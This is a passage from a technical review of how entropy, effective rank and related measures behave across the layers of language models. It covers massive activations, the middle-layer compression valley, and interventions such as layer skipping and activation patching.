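*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses Roy and Vetterli's original 2007 definition of effective rank, which is the exponential of an entropy computed from the singular values without squaring them. *RankMe*, a common measure of the quality of a model's representations, uses the same formula. *Diff-eRank* (2024) instead takes the effective rank of the covariance matrix, whose singular values are already squares, so the result is the exponential of the matrix-based entropy. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses "EffRank"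 for 1/p₁, where p₁ is the largest share.

| Definition | Value for singular values 3 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 1.75 |
| Exponential of the entropy of their squares | 1.38 |
| 1 divided by the largest squared share | 1.11 |

Squaring makes large values larger relative to small ones, so the measure computed from squared singular values can never exceed the one computed from the singular values themselves. *Layer by Layer* presents a theorem with the opposite inequality. Its proof rescales both the singular values and their squares to sum to 1 but still uses one set as the squares of the other, which is correct only when just one singular value is above zero.

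*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measures how much the choice matters in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024-dimensional hidden states. At layer 14 of 28, the effective rank was 121 without squaring and 1.06 with it. A reader could conclude from the first number that the states fill over a hundred directions, and from the second that they lie almost on a line.

### Choices that change the answer

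Three other choices are whether to subtract the average state (*centring*), whether to scale every token's state to the same length, and which tokens to include. A three-token prompt with the states (10, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) shows their effects:

| Treatment | Squared singular values | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 and 2 | 0.14 |
| Centre | 54 and 2 | 0.22 |
| Scale each state to length 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.92 |
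| Remove the first token | 2 and 2 | 1.00 |
| Remove the first token, then centre | 2 and 0 | 0 |

Without any treatment, the long first state accounts for nearly the whole spectrum. Removing it raises the entropy to the maximum, but centring the two remaining states then lowers the entropy to zero, because they differ in only one direction. Uncentred entropy describes the states' directions from the origin, while centred entropy describes their differences from their average. Both are legitimate, but researchers have to report which one they used.

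Centring can also reverse a trend. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B three times with different random seeds and a learning rate that was far too high, and computed RankMe from the last layer. The centred version fell in all three runs, while the uncentred version rose in two.

Raw entropy rises with prompt length because more tokens can fill more directions. Dividing it by the logarithm of the largest possible rank (the smaller of the number of tokens and the number of coordinates) puts prompts on a common scale. *Layer by Layer* found that normalised entropy still grew with length, but more slowly, so comparing prompts of equal length is safest.

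The rows can come from one prompt or from many. *Layer by Layer* calls the entropy of the tokens within one prompt *prompt entropy*. For *dataset entropy*, each row is the average of one prompt's token states. Suppose two prompts both have the token states (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a prompt entropy of 1 bit, but their averages are identical, so the dataset entropy is zero. If instead both tokens in one prompt have the state (1, 0) and both tokens in the other have the state (0, 1), the prompt entropies are zero and the dataset entropy is 1 bit. The claim that a model compresses its input could therefore refer to a fall in either entropy, and one can fall while the other rises.

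### The middle-layer advantage

*Layer by Layer* tested the common practice of using a vector from a model's last layer to represent a text. It took vectors from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, and scored them on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Mamba processes text with a running memory instead of attention. The tasks included classifying texts, grouping them by topic, ranking search results and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

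In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average gain from using the best layer ranged from 2% to 16%, and that layer was often near the middle of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues later ran the same 32 tasks on larger models that predict the next token and found that scores peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network.

To explain the advantage, *Layer by Layer* computed seven measures at each layer. Three were prompt entropy, dataset entropy and effective rank. A fourth, *curvature*, is the average angle through which the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next. The other three (InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME) measure whether a text keeps a similar representation despite added typing errors.

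On Wikipedia text, prompt entropy in Pythia-410M dipped sharply in the middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Of the five image models, only the one that predicts patches one after another had a dip. The paper concludes that training a model to predict a sequence step by step causes the dip, and that it reflects a balance between keeping useful information and discarding noise.

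The evidence that entropy explains the task scores is weaker. For Pythia-410M, the paper reports strong distance correlations between the scores and every measure, with the strongest for DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. Distance correlation runs from 0 to 1 and also detects curved relationships. The paper's rank correlations for entropy were negative, so layers with lower entropy tended to have higher scores. That is consistent with the compression explanation but hard to reconcile with the paper's own theory, which links higher entropy to more robust representations. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same question, reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama 3's intermediate layers and its performance on the MMLU exam. It calls this strongly negative, but a linear relationship of that strength accounts for only 18% of the variation.

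These correlations also rest on few independent observations, because Pythia-410M has only 24 layers and neighbouring layers resemble each other. If task scores have one broad peak and entropy has one broad dip in the same region, almost any measure of association will be high, whether or not the two are connected. In slides for a talk on *Layer by Layer*, Oscar Skean advises measuring prompt entropy to find the best layers, and testing layers between 20% and 70% of the model's depth. Testing the layers directly is more reliable than using entropy to choose them.

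### How one token can create the valley

A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in the hidden state of one token. Sun and colleagues described the phenomenon in 2024, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises their work. The values appear in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at punctuation that separates parts of a text, and they barely change with the input. They seem to act as a constant that attention can use. When Sun and colleagues gave a model explicit parameters for this purpose, massive activations did not form.

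*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks, which strongly amplify tokens whose hidden states point in a particular direction. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the large values persist through the middle of the network unless a later layer cancels them.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that such a token must lower matrix-based entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let a be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

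σ₁² ≥ M + aR

The largest squared singular value is the largest sum of the states' squared components along any single direction. Along the first token's direction, the first token contributes M to this sum and the other tokens contribute aR, so the largest squared singular value is at least M + aR.

Dividing by M + R, and writing c for M/R, gives a lower limit on the largest share of the spectrum:

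p₁ ≥ p = (c + a) / (c + 1)

For a given largest share, entropy is highest when the remainder spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank. This gives the upper bound

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. The first token's hidden state has length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 10. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 9,900 and c is 101. Even if no other state points along the first one's direction (a = 0), p is 0.990. With r = 100, the three terms are 0.014, 0.065 and 0.065, so the entropy is at most 0.14 bits. Without such a long state, the entropy of 100 states could reach 6.6 bits.

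The directions of the 99 ordinary tokens hardly affect this value. The entropy is 0.144 bits if they are all perpendicular to one another, and 0.079 bits if they all lie on one line perpendicular to the first token. Going from 99 directions to one therefore lowers the entropy by only 0.065 bits. Without the first token, the same change would lower it from 6.6 bits to zero.

The effect depends strongly on the ratio of lengths. If the first token has length 100 instead of 1,000, the bound rises to 4.3 bits. The effect also depends on prompt length. With 999 ordinary tokens instead of 99, the bound is 1.34 bits. That is 13% of the maximum for 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% for 100 tokens. Normalised entropy can therefore rise with prompt length simply because more tokens dilute the first one.

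### Correlation and ablation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the account on six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. They computed how much the length of the first token's hidden state and the entropy changed from each layer to the next. The average correlation between the two changes was −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. They describe Llama 3 8B as an extreme outlier because its first token's hidden state is already very long at almost every layer, so the length rarely changes.

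This correlation adds little to the theorem. Entropy is computed from a matrix that includes the first token's hidden state, so a sudden increase in that state's length has to lower the entropy. A single layer where both quantities change hugely can also bring the correlation close to −1, whatever the values at the other layers.

Their *ablation*, which removes part of a model to see what changes, is better evidence. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted only the update that the first layer's feed-forward part makes to the first token. Entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits through the network, whereas before it had fallen to 0.02 bits. The first token's hidden state stayed within twice the length of the others instead of growing about a hundredfold. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in several stages, and the valley disappeared only when they removed every stage.

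The unit of these values is somewhat uncertain. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give them in bits, but label entropy as "normalized" in other plots of what appears to be the same quantity. If 0.5 means half a bit, the ablated model's states still fill only about 1.4 directions, and most of the compression survives. If it means half the maximum, the ablation removed most of the compression. The second reading seems more likely, because when the first token's hidden state is 100 times as long as the others, the entropy of a 100-token prompt can reach only 0.02 of its maximum, which matches the value before ablation.

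In Llama 3 8B, the ablation also eliminated *attention sinks*, which are heads that put much of their attention on an uninformative token, usually the first. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think sinks and the valley have the same cause, although they found models in which sinks persisted after the valley disappeared. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also describes a change to training, called V-scale, that suppressed massive activations but not sinks. Massive activations mathematically guarantee low entropy, but whether they are linked to sinks depends on the model.

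### Recomputing without the first token

Anyone who finds a compression valley should recompute the curve after deleting the first token's row from Z. The model should still read the whole text, because if the token were deleted from the text, another token could take over its role. Unlike an ablation, deleting the row leaves the model's computation unchanged, so the new curve describes the other tokens' hidden states as the model normally computes them.

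Removing the first token may not be enough, since massive activations can also occur at delimiters. If another token in the example above had a length of 1,000, the entropy after removing the first would again be at most 0.14 bits. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation, the token with the largest activation changes more often between neighbouring layers. A researcher can list every token whose length is more than, for instance, ten times the median at any layer, and leave those tokens out at all layers. Plotting the largest share p₁ alongside the entropy shows whether one direction still dominates.

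Scaling every state to the same length is an alternative that needs no list. It keeps the first token but gives it no more weight than any other. Wang's measurements on Qwen3-0.6B, which pool about 31,000 token states from 256 texts, are the closest available test of how this scaling affects the valley.

| Layer | Scaling | Share of the largest direction | Effective rank with squares | Effective rank without squares |
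|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | None | 99.5% | 1.06 | 121 |
| Last | None | 13.4% | 193 | 823 |
| 14 of 28 | Each token | 5.8% | 309 | 782 |
| Last | Each token | 13.1% | 192 | 818 |

Before scaling, the middle layer appears to have collapsed. After scaling, its effective rank with squares is well above the last layer's, so the ordinary tokens show no collapse. Without squares, it stays slightly below the last layer's. These values come from two layers of one small model and are calculated over many texts together rather than for each prompt. Other models could still have a real valley, but the raw curve is poor evidence of one.

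### Does low entropy mean less information?

Matrix-based entropy can fall without any loss of information. For example, two tokens with the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an entropy of 1 bit. If a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000, the states become (1000, 0) and (0, 1), and the entropy drops to about 0.00002 bits. The two tokens are still perfectly distinguishable, and the next layer could undo the scaling.

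In most current models, the next layer normalises each token's state vector before its attention and feed-forward parts read it, which removes differences in length between the vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical inputs with few large coordinates. These inputs can carry very little information about the text, but normalisation leaves the directions of the other tokens' states largely intact.

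Massive activations can also explain a finding in *Layer by Layer* that seemed to favour compression. Entropy dropped markedly after each addition to the residual stream, while the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts showed only mild compression. The paper suggests that the additions filter out noise. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream carries the massive activation forward from the layer that created it, while most later updates contain no activation of similar size.

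In the paper, replacing words in a prompt with repeats lowered the entropy of Pythia-410M's middle layers, and random tokens raised it, mainly in the first few layers. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, kept higher entropy than the plain Qwen2.5. These differences may all reflect the ordinary tokens, but a change in the length of the first token's hidden state relative to the rest would also produce them. Recomputing the curves without the first token would distinguish between the two explanations.

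The middle layers' task scores were measured directly, so this dispute casts doubt only on the proposed reason for their usefulness. Models also don't seem to need low entropy in their middle layers. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models whose middle layers read and write fewer coordinates than the early and late ones. At 2 billion parameters, this design had a loss of 2.726, compared with 2.751 for an ordinary model of the same size. They report that it also reduced the collapse of representations in the middle layers. The design changes much else about the computation, so the lower loss can't be attributed to the higher entropy.

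Researchers can also test whether a layer has discarded information by trying to recover it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to identify the input token from its hidden state at each layer. Accuracy was lowest around the middle of the network and partly recovered in later layers. This is more direct evidence than entropy that middle layers make some information harder to recover, although a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

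### When meaning separates from wording

If compression removes superficial detail and keeps meaning, the layers with the lowest entropy should represent meaning best. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer succeeded if its representations of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the distractor.

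The tests covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, along with two models trained to represent texts as vectors. When the states of all tokens were averaged, success often dipped in the middle layers, at 40–60% of the depth, before recovering. This dip occurred where entropy was lowest and starting to recover. The models separated meaning from wording more reliably only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. On MTEB, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity followed a similar course and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one.

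This conflicts with the mid-depth peak in *Layer by Layer* and in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' larger models. In all of these studies, the last layer was not always the best choice, but the position of the best layer differed. The studies used different models, and Rizwan and colleagues found that the shape of the curve varied with the kind of task. For example, scores for ranking search results barely changed with depth, while scores for grouping texts generally rose. An average over 32 tasks can therefore peak at a different layer than the scores for individual tasks.

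Massive activations could contribute to the dip in the sentence test. If the average includes a first token whose state vector is very long, that token dominates the sentence's vector and makes all sentences look alike. When the test used only the last token's state, success tended to level off or rise slowly over the same layers. But massive activations can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues also found a similar dip with full attention, where tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, even though entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. The dip can therefore occur without low entropy or a recovery from it.

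A model with a higher effective rank isn't necessarily better either. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on eight examples. Its loss on new text was 75% higher than that of a normally trained copy, but the effective rank of its last layer nearly doubled, from 175 to 329.

### Choosing layers for a draft model

*Surfing the Activation Wave* puts matrix-based entropy to practical use in *speculative decoding*, where a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. This is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time. In a system called EAGLE3, the draft model receives hidden states from three of the large model's layers, by default an early layer, the middle layer and a late one.

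*Surfing the Activation Wave* proposes choosing the three layers whose joined states have the highest matrix-based entropy. Adding up the layers' separate entropies would not work, because two layers can fill the same directions. The method starts with the single layers that have the highest entropy, tries combining each with every other layer, keeps the best combinations and repeats. For the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it chose layers 5, 23 and 35 (counting from 0) instead of the default 2, 18 and 33.

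On a benchmark with a wide range of tasks, the large model accepted 1.6% to 2.2% more tokens on average when the draft model read the new layers. A draft model that read only layer 28, the best single layer by entropy, matched or slightly beat the one that read the three default layers. The gain is modest, but changing the layers adds no overhead once the draft model is trained.

It is less clear that entropy is responsible. As a control, the study used the three layers with the lowest joint entropy (0, 1 and 35), and this draft model did worst. But the winning set, layers 5, 23 and 35, also includes layer 35, so the two sets differ only in their other two layers. Layers 0 and 1 have had little chance to combine information from different tokens, which could explain the poor result regardless of entropy. A fairer control would compare sets at similar depths with different entropies. Entropy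 alone was also insufficient for selecting layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose first layer has high entropy. When choosing a single layer for either model, the study required it to come from the second half of the network.

The goal here was high entropy, but in *Layer by Layer* the layers with low entropy did better. The tasks differ, since a draft model needs detail about the next few tokens that a text classifier doesn't. Matrix-based entropy therefore can't rank layers by quality in general, and researchers have to determine for each use whether high or low values are better.

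### A Jensen-Shannon divergence for covariances

JSD between two spectra ignores which directions the states fill, as noted earlier. Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo (2023), in *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, solve this by pooling the groups before computing the entropy. In the simplest version, the researcher scales every state to length 1 and computes an uncentred covariance matrix for each group, which is the average of xxᵀ over its states x. The eigenvalues of each matrix sum to 1. With S for the entropy of the eigenvalues, the representation JSD is

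S(½(C_P + C_Q)) − ½ S(C_P) − ½ S(C_Q)

where C_P and C_Q are the two covariance matrices. The formula has the same form as ordinary JSD, with matrices in place of distributions, and the result also runs from 0 to 1 bit.

Suppose every state in group A is (1, 0) and every state in group B is (0, 1). Each group's matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue and an entropy of zero. The pooled matrix has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, so the representation JSD is 1 bit. If group B is at (0.71, 0.71) instead, its states are closer to group A's, the pooled eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, and the representation JSD falls to 0.60 bits. Ordinary JSD is 1 bit in both cases because the groups never share a state, and it doesn't account for how close their states are. Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo prove that the representation JSD never exceeds the ordinary one.

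The simple version misses some differences. If group A is at (1, 0) and group B is at (−1, 0), their covariance matrices are the same and the divergence is zero. A *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two states, can fix this. It implicitly maps each state into a space with more dimensions, where the covariances can differ. A Gaussian kernel scores similarity as exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the states and w is a width that the researcher chooses. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

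The result then depends on the kernel width. The groups at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are a distance of 2 apart, and their divergence is 0.99 bits with a width of 1 but 0.08 bits with a width of 10. With a very narrow kernel, every state counts as unlike every other, so even two samples from one distribution would seem to differ. The shuffled-label baseline used for binned states is therefore needed here too. The computation takes time proportional to n³ for n states, although approximations can reduce this.

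Hoyos Osorio, Skean and colleagues had earlier built a similar measure from Rényi entropy in *The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence* (2021). They divide each entry of the Gram matrix by the lengths of the two states it compares, which has the same effect as scaling every state to the same length. Every state then counts equally, so a massive activation can't dominate. In their tests on artificial data, entropy orders above 2 detected a difference in spread better, while an order close to 1 worked better in an experiment on images of handwritten digits. The order is therefore another choice to report.

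No published work appears to use the representation JSD on the layers of a language model. Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo tested it on other problems, such as detecting whether two samples come from the same distribution and adapting a classifier to new data. It could work well for comparing, for example, true and false statements at each layer, because it needs neither bins nor a trained classifier. The simple version without a kernel width is a sensible starting point. With a Gaussian kernel, the researcher could set the width to a fixed multiple of the median distance between states at each layer, so that an overall increase in the states' lengths is not mistaken for a growing difference between the groups.

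## Testing whether a change in the curve is a change in computation

A curve can bend at some layer while the model's computation stays much the same, because the lens, the lengths of the hidden-state vectors or the choice of tokens can also cause a bend. Testing whether the computation changed means ruling out these other causes, then altering the layer to see whether the output changes as predicted.

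### Other causes of a bend

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The lens starts or stops working at that layer | Repeat with a second lens and with a measure that needs none, such as cosine similarity |
| The hidden states grow longer | Plot their lengths, and rescale the states to a common length before measuring |
| One token has a massive activation | Recompute without that token |
| The sample is small | Resample the texts, and shuffle group labels when comparing groups |
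| A few tokens change a lot, or different tokens change at different layers | Plot the layer at which each token changes most |
| The architecture produces the bend without training | Compute the same curve for an untrained model |
| The bend depends on which words occur, not on how they combine | Shuffle the order of the tokens |

Changing the length of the states can change JSD a great deal even when their directions stay fixed. Suppose two prompts give the logits (2, 1) and (1, 2) at one layer. The cosine distance between these logits is 0.2, and the JSD between the predictions is 0.16 bits. If the next layer only multiplies both states by five and the lens omits normalisation, the JSD rises to 0.94 bits while the cosine distance stays at 0.2. Comparing JSD with a measure that ignores length, such as cosine distance, therefore reveals this effect.

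Sampling noise affects the location of a bend as well as its size. Every noisy curve has a largest step, so finding one is weak evidence of a bend. To test the location, a researcher can draw the same number of texts at random with replacement, recompute the curve, note the layer with the largest step, and repeat 1,000 times. The resampling should draw whole texts, not single tokens. If the largest step falls between layers 14 and 17 in 95% of the repeats, its location is fairly secure, but if it ranges from layer 6 to layer 25, the data don't locate a bend.

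The average entropy curve can also bend because of a small minority of tokens. If 90 tokens stay at 3 bits in every layer and 10 others drop from 12 bits to 2 at layer 20, the average falls from 3.9 to 2.9 bits at that layer.

The untrained model is a useful control because some trends result simply from adding vectors together. Csordás, Manning and Potts point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) that before training, the outputs of all layers have the same expected length, while the running sum keeps growing. If the state starts with a length of 1 and each layer adds an unrelated vector of length 1, the fourth layer's update is half as long as the state it changes, and the 25th layer's is a fifth as long. Neighbouring states therefore become more alike with depth even without training. This is enough to explain a gradual decline in the difference between layers,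 but not a sudden drop. The control is less informative for lens entropy, because an untrained model's predictions are usually almost flat at every layer.

Shuffling the tokens of each text keeps its vocabulary but destroys its grammar and most of its meaning. If the curve still bends at the same layer, the bend probably comes from individual words or positions. The height of the curve is less informative here because shuffled text is harder to predict, which itself raises entropy.

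### Skipping, swapping and patching

None of these controls changes the model's computation on a normal input. Three interventions do.

Skipping a layer, as in the Entropy-Lens test, deletes only that layer's update to the hidden state. Setting the whole hidden state to zero is much more drastic because it also deletes everything the earlier layers added.

Swapping neighbouring layers, so that layer ℓ+1 runs before layer ℓ, tests whether the two depend on each other. Suppose the state is the number 1, the first layer adds 2, and the second adds a copy of its input. The normal order gives 6 and the swapped order gives 4. If the second layer added 3 regardless of its input, both orders would give 6.

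Patching requires two runs, usually on a matched pair of prompts. The researcher saves a hidden state from one run, puts it in the same place in the other, and lets the model continue. If the patched run's prediction moves towards that of the run the state came from, the state carried information that distinguishes the prompts.

Each method can mislead. Skipping a layer gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar inputs. Later layers can also compensate for a missing one, which hides its importance. Patching can mislead when the patched position is also the one that makes the prediction. At the last layer, the state at that position alone determines the output, so a patch there always succeeds completely. Success at late layers is therefore expected. The layer at which success begins to rise is more informative, but it shows where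 information arrives at the position, not necessarily where the model computed it.

An intervention should test a prediction from the curve that could turn out to be false. If a bend at layer 12 marks an important step, skipping layer 12 should do more harm than skipping layer 11 or 13. It should also do more harm on inputs where the bend is large than on inputs where it is small. The Entropy-Lens test does not include this second comparison.

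### Four proposed stages

The best-known attempt to combine curves with interventions is *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They skipped each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping neighbours generally did less harm than skipping a layer. Skipping or swapping the first layer, however, left every model with predictions of very high entropy. Belrose and colleagues had already found that deleting any single layer other than the first barely worsened a model's predictions.

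From these results and several other measurements in five model families, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining pieces of words and names | Great sensitivity to intervention, and attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building up meaning from context | Classifiers identify a word's sense best around mid-depth, while lens entropy is still high |
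| Prediction ensembling | Turning meaning into candidate next tokens | Lens entropy starts to fall, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removing unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The interventions give much stronger evidence that the first layer is special than that there is a boundary in the middle of the network. Skipping a layer does little harm on either side of the proposed change from feature engineering to prediction, so the evidence for that boundary comes from the lens curves, the classifiers and the neuron counts. The lens curves and the neuron counts both assume that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the unembedding. The logit lens multiplies a hidden state by the unembedding, and the counts identify promoting and suppressing neurons by multiplying each neuron's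 output direction by it. If earlier layers use different coordinates, both methods will miss what happens there and will seem to show prediction starting at the same depth.

Lad and colleagues tested the last stage more directly by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction below that of the unaltered model, as expected if this stage sharpens predictions. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, so the lower entropy was probably not just overconfidence.

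Lad, Lee and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average. They called the scheme "a framework" in the earlier version of the paper and "a hypothesis" in the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

### What the second half of the network does

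Csordás and colleagues asked whether a layer matters only for the next token or whether later computations also build on it, a question that ordinary layer skipping cannot answer. They mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school mathematics problems. After skipping a layer, they measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects after it.

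Layers in the second half of the model mattered about as much for the current prediction as earlier ones, but skipping them changed the updates of later layers much less than skipping earlier ones did. Apart from a few layers at the very top, the second-half layers had almost no effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction instead of producing intermediate results for later use.

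Several curves changed at about the same depth as the intervention results. The KL divergence between the logit-lens distribution and the final one began to fall, and the two distributions shared more of their top five tokens. Layer updates became smaller relative to the hidden state, and their cosine similarity with it changed from mostly negative to positive, meaning that layers went from partly cancelling the state to reinforcing it.

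This is better support for a mid-network boundary than the lens curves alone, because the skipping experiment needs no lens. However, small updates and weak effects on later layers are partly the same finding, since skipping a layer that adds little to the state can hardly change what later layers receive. Ten problems is also a small sample, but the analysis recorded the largest effect over all tokens and problems, so a low value means that even the most affected case changed little.

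The study also bears on whether harder problems need deeper layers. It summarises the importance e(ℓ) of each layer for later tokens in a *depth score*:

d = Σ ℓ e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. With importances of 3, 1 and 0 for three layers, it is 1.25; with 1, 1 and 2, it is 2.25. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions. This makes it less safe to assume that a late-settling prediction reflects a longer chain of reasoning inside the network. It doesn't refute the idea behind the deep-thinking ratio, because a token's settling depth and a layer's influence on later tokens are different quantities.

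Some models do learn to use deeper layers for later steps instead of a fixed depth. Csordás and colleagues saw this in small models they trained from scratch on mathematics, most clearly when the model applied the same layers repeatedly and was not trained to predict the questions.

The results from Csordás and colleagues change how one should read the earlier four-stage account by Lad and colleagues, who took declining attention to the previous five tokens as a sign that early layers handle local context. Csordás and colleagues object that the decline could equally mean that later layers attend to more distant tokens, or to a larger number of tokens. Their test directly measures whether later tokens use a layer's output.

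### Large changes in unimportant layers

Fine-tuning is a clean way to test whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they averaged the KL divergence between attention rows before and after fine-tuning.

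They estimated importance with *edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of giving a connection between two components its value from a corrupted input, such as a film review with the emotional words masked. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer. Actually patching these connections reduced performance much more than patching 400 random ones, so the approximation had found components that matter.

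Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections, and they describe the relation as weak. They also measured how evenly each quantity was spread across layers by treating each layer's share of the total as a probability, computing the entropy, and dividing it by its maximum. The result for importance was between 0.40 and 0.74, which in a 16-layer model corresponds to between about three and eight equally important layers. Attention change was more evenly spread.

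Part of that difference in spread could come from the method. Keeping only the top 400 connections sets the importance of all others to zero, which tends to lower the entropy, while the calculation for attention kept every layer. The mismatch in location is harder to explain this way, but it is less surprising given that a layer can be important because of its feed-forward part while its attention stays the same. A peak in divergence between a base model and its fine-tuned version therefore identifies a candidate layer for an intervention, but does not establish that the layer is responsible for the new behaviour.

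### Diverging predictions from similar states

Two measures of change can also give conflicting results. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared hidden states in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B at words with two meanings, such as "mouse" (the animal or the device). They used roughly 240 to 260 word pairs for each model. The table gives their GPT-2 averages for words with unrelated meanings.

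| Layers | Cosine distance between hidden states | KL divergence between predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.069 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.215 | 10.70 |
| Late | 0.167 | 16.45 |

The predictions differed most in the late layers, where the states had become somewhat more alike. The other two models showed the same pattern, except that the distance between states rose again at Qwen's last layer. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late states still distinguish the meanings but that cosine distance no longer measures this distinction well.

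Two hidden states can be close in cosine distance and still lead to different predictions. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02, but an unembedding that depends on the second coordinate can favour a different word for each. However, the growth in KL divergence could well come from the scale of the hidden states instead. The description of the method doesn't mention the final normalisation before the unembedding, and omitting it would inflate the divergence as the states lengthen. The average of 16.45 in the late layers is suspiciously large. If it is in nats, it equals the divergence when one context makes a token certain and the other gives it a probability of about 7 in 100 million. Repeating the calculation with normalisation would show how much of the rise is due to scale.

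It is also unclear how much of the distance reflects meaning. One pair in the paper is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "bank" cannot reflect "river" or "deposit", which come later. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found smaller distances at every layer of Llama. But those sentences share all their words. A stricter control would use a word with the same meaning in two sentences that differ as much as those in the original pairs.

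They then patched the state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. In GPT-2, the share of the top ten predictions that matched the source sentence rose from 34% for early layers to 77–79% for middle layers and 96–97% for late ones. The late figure is almost guaranteed, because the patched state is the one that produces the prediction. The rise between early and middle layers is more informative, because it shows that the middle states already determine most of the difference in output, well before the late peak in KL divergence.

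### JSD as the size of an effect

JSD is best justified when it compares a model's normal output with its output after an intervention. Both are actual predictions over the same vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't require a lens or bins, and the final normalisation has already set their scale.

Yan and colleagues used it this way to find the layers through which hints about a user's identity affect film recommendations. For each pair of matched conversations, with and without hints, they took these steps:

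1. Run both conversations and compute the JSD between their next-token distributions, D.
2. Save the hidden state at the last token of the conversation with hints, after the attention part of one layer.
3. Put that state in the same place in the neutral run, and let the model finish.
4. Compute the JSD between the patched distribution and the one with hints.
5. Convert it to a score, 1 − JSD(patched, with hints) / (D + 0.005), and limit the score to the range from 0 to 1.

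A score of 0 means the patch brought the neutral prediction no closer to the other prediction, and a score of 1 means the patch reproduced the other prediction. The constant 0.005, in nats, prevents division by a number near zero. Yan and colleagues also dropped the 40% of pairs with the smallest D, because we can't learn much from a patch if the hints hardly changed the prediction.

Suppose the neutral forecast is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the forecast with hints is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Then D is 0.365 bits. A patch that gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has transferred half of the change in probability, but the remaining JSD is 0.099 bits, so the score is 0.73. The score exceeds a half because JSD behaves like a squared distance. Taking the square roots of D and the remaining JSD first would give 0.48.

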